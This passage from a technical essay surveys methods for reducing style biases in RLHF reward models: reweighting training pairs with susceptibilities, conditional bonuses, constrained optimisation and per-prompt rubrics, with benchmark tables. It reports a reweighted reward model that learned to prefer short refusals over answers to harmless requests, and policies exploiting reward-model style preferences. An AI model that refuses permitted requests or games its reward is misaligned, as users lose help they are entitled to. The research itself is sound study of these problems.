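Reward models learn many style biases from their preference data, so another approach is to change how much each training pair counts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs.

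They define the bias with RM-Bench, which has three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in Markdown. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard pairs. A reward model that relies on style should therefore do well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

The method works as follows:

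1. Train a reward model in the usual way.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of the network that still fit the training data well.
3. Measure how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs across these versions. If versions that do better on a training pair also do better on Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should help with Hard pairs.
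4. Calculate the smallest change in weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two.
5. Train a new reward model with these weights.

Step 3 uses a covariance called a susceptibility:

χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L)

Here φ is the loss on a group of benchmark pairs, ℓ_j is the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on pair j should lower φ. When a pair's calculated weight is below zero, Wang, Donoway and Murfet swap its preferred and rejected responses. They did this for 5.3% of the data.

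They tried one target for the whole benchmark and another that treats five kinds of prompt separately. The results are averages over five runs. The last column is our estimate of how much a richer style raises the score, in standard deviations of the score gap. We assume that the gaps are Gaussian and that style shifts them equally in Easy and Hard pairs.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Implied effect of style |
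|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% | 0.67 |
| One overall target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% | 0.23 |
| Separate targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% | 0.43 |

With the overall target, the effect of style falls by about two thirds. Accuracy on pairs of matching style hardly changes, so the reward model doesn't become better at judging content.

The remaining bias is uneven. On chat prompts, Easy and Hard accuracy end up almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%. On code, they are 73.2% and 29.4%, about the same as before. The new weights also seem to depend more on length than on formatting. Among training pairs of similar length, they had almost no correlation with differences in bullets, numbered lists or headers.

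In correcting for length, the overall target also taught the reward model to favour refusals, which are usually short, over answers to harmless requests that only sound dangerous. On Easy pairs, the model's accuracy in preferring the answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss of accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the improvement on Hard pairs.

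Separate targets avoided this collapse but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because the targets came from RM-Bench, which was also used to measure success. But Wang, Donoway and Murfet consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so a new set of counterfactual pairs would be a stronger test.

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Developers can reuse the weights for related models. With the overall target, the reused weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are all for reward models, so they don't show how much less a policy would exploit style.

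### Conditions and limits

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change when a style rule applies. Dong and colleagues' experiment showed the benefit of giving a length bonus only to correct answers. This condition stops the bonus from rewarding wrong answers, but it doesn't reduce the style preference among correct ones. Suppose the earlier bonus of 0.1 points for lists applies only to correct answers, with β = 0.05 and lists in 20% of the reference policy's answers. The best policy then uses lists in 65% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The condition also requires a reliable check of correctness, which is often unavailable for advice or creative writing.

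Another option is to replace the bonus with a limit. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studied policies trained on several reward models at once. Each reward is a useful guide only up to a point, beyond which a higher reward can accompany worse human ratings. The paper found that these points depend on how the rewards correlate. Its method adjusts each reward's weight during training to keep that reward within its useful range.

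The same idea could control a style. Suppose a developer wants lists in at least 30% of answers. Training would maximise

E[R] + μ · (share of lists − 0.30) − β · KL

where μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that changes during training. It rises while the share is below 30%, falls while the share is above it, and never goes below zero.

With base rewards unrelated to format, the odds of a list need to rise by a factor of 1.71 to go from 20% to 30%. At β = 0.05, μ settles at 0.027. At β = 0.01, it settles at 0.005, and lists still make up 30% of answers. The fixed bonus of 0.1 would have produced 65% and 99.98%. **With a limit, the developer chooses how common the style should be, instead of choosing a number of points and hoping for a suitable result.**

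The developer still has to find the right limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find it for a reward model. The developer trains policies to maximise the reward without a KL penalty, then plots a separate measure of quality against the reward to see where quality stops improving. The developer can then train a policy that stays as close as possible to the reference policy while reaching that level of reward. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a method that searches for the limits during a single run. For a style, the developer could instead ask the intended raters how often they want it.

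A limit on the average doesn't determine where the policy uses the style. The policy could reach 30% by writing lists for recipes, where they help, or for questions about grief, where they probably don't. Which it does depends on the base reward, so the base reward's biases still matter. A minimum also doesn't correct a reward model that already favours lists. Once the share of lists passes 30%, μ falls to zero and the base reward can keep raising the share, so the developer would need a maximum as well.

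When base rewards tie, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of μ, just as it cancels the size of a fixed bonus. The push towards lists would then stay at full strength until μ reached zero, so the share could swing above and below the target. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid this.

### Criteria for each prompt

A fixed rule treats every prompt alike, although a recipe may need a list and a letter of condolence should not have one. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), Weng, Hu and colleagues use separate criteria for each prompt, written before the policy produces any answers. GPT-5 drafts a list of weighted requirements, and another model writes short programs to check explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

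The reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. A language model judges whether the answer meets each requirement fully, partly or not at all, which gives the rubric score s_r. The share of programs that the answer passes gives s_c. A language model also rates the whole answer out of ten, which gives s_g after division by ten. The reward is

(s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

or (s_r + α · s_g) / (1 + α) if the prompt contains nothing a program can check.

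Suppose the criteria for the bread question give three points for explaining that yeast makes gas, two for how the dough traps it and one for kneading, temperature and timing. The rubric scores are:

| Answer | Length | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 300 words | 1.00 |
| Full, tightened | 200 words | 1.00 |
| Medium | 150 words | 0.83 |
| Short | 60 words | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 90 words | 0.00 |

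Padding the full answer or dropping useful information from it does not increase the policy's reward. By contrast, with a length penalty of half a point per 100 words, the tightened full answer ranked only just above the short one.

Style can still affect the reward through the overall rating, especially when rubric scores tie. If the judge gives lists one extra mark out of ten, the reward rises by 0.05 when α is 1 and there are no programs. At β = 0.05, that multiplies the odds of a list by 2.7. Weng and colleagues reduce α during training, which limits the effect. At α = 0.2, the factor would be 1.4. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would magnify small rating differences when rewards nearly tie.

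Their results on RM-Bench show why better judgement and less style bias aren't the same thing:

| Judge | Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Overall rating only | 85.1% | 80.5% | 74.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | With criteria | 90.6% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Overall rating only | 89.6% | 87.9% | 85.1% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | With criteria | 94.6% | 91.7% | 87.1% | 7.5 |

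Criteria improved accuracy for both judges on every kind of pair. But for the stronger judge, the criteria helped more when the correct answer had the richer style, so the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard widened.

Weng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards, keeping the prompts and training settings the same:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench | Average, including IFBench |
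|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Training with the criteria improved instruction following, as measured by IFEval and IFBench, much more than training with the ordinary reward model did. On writing, the full method led by only 0.6 points. None of these benchmarks isolates style, so they can't show whether the policies used less unnecessary formatting.

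The criteria can also contain a style preference. If GPT-5 required a "clear structure" for most prompts and the judge looked for headings, the requirement would act much like a fixed formatting bonus. But this bias would be easier to find than one inside a reward model, because developers could count how often each kind of style requirement appears before training, ask the intended raters whether it suits the prompt, and delete it where it doesn't.
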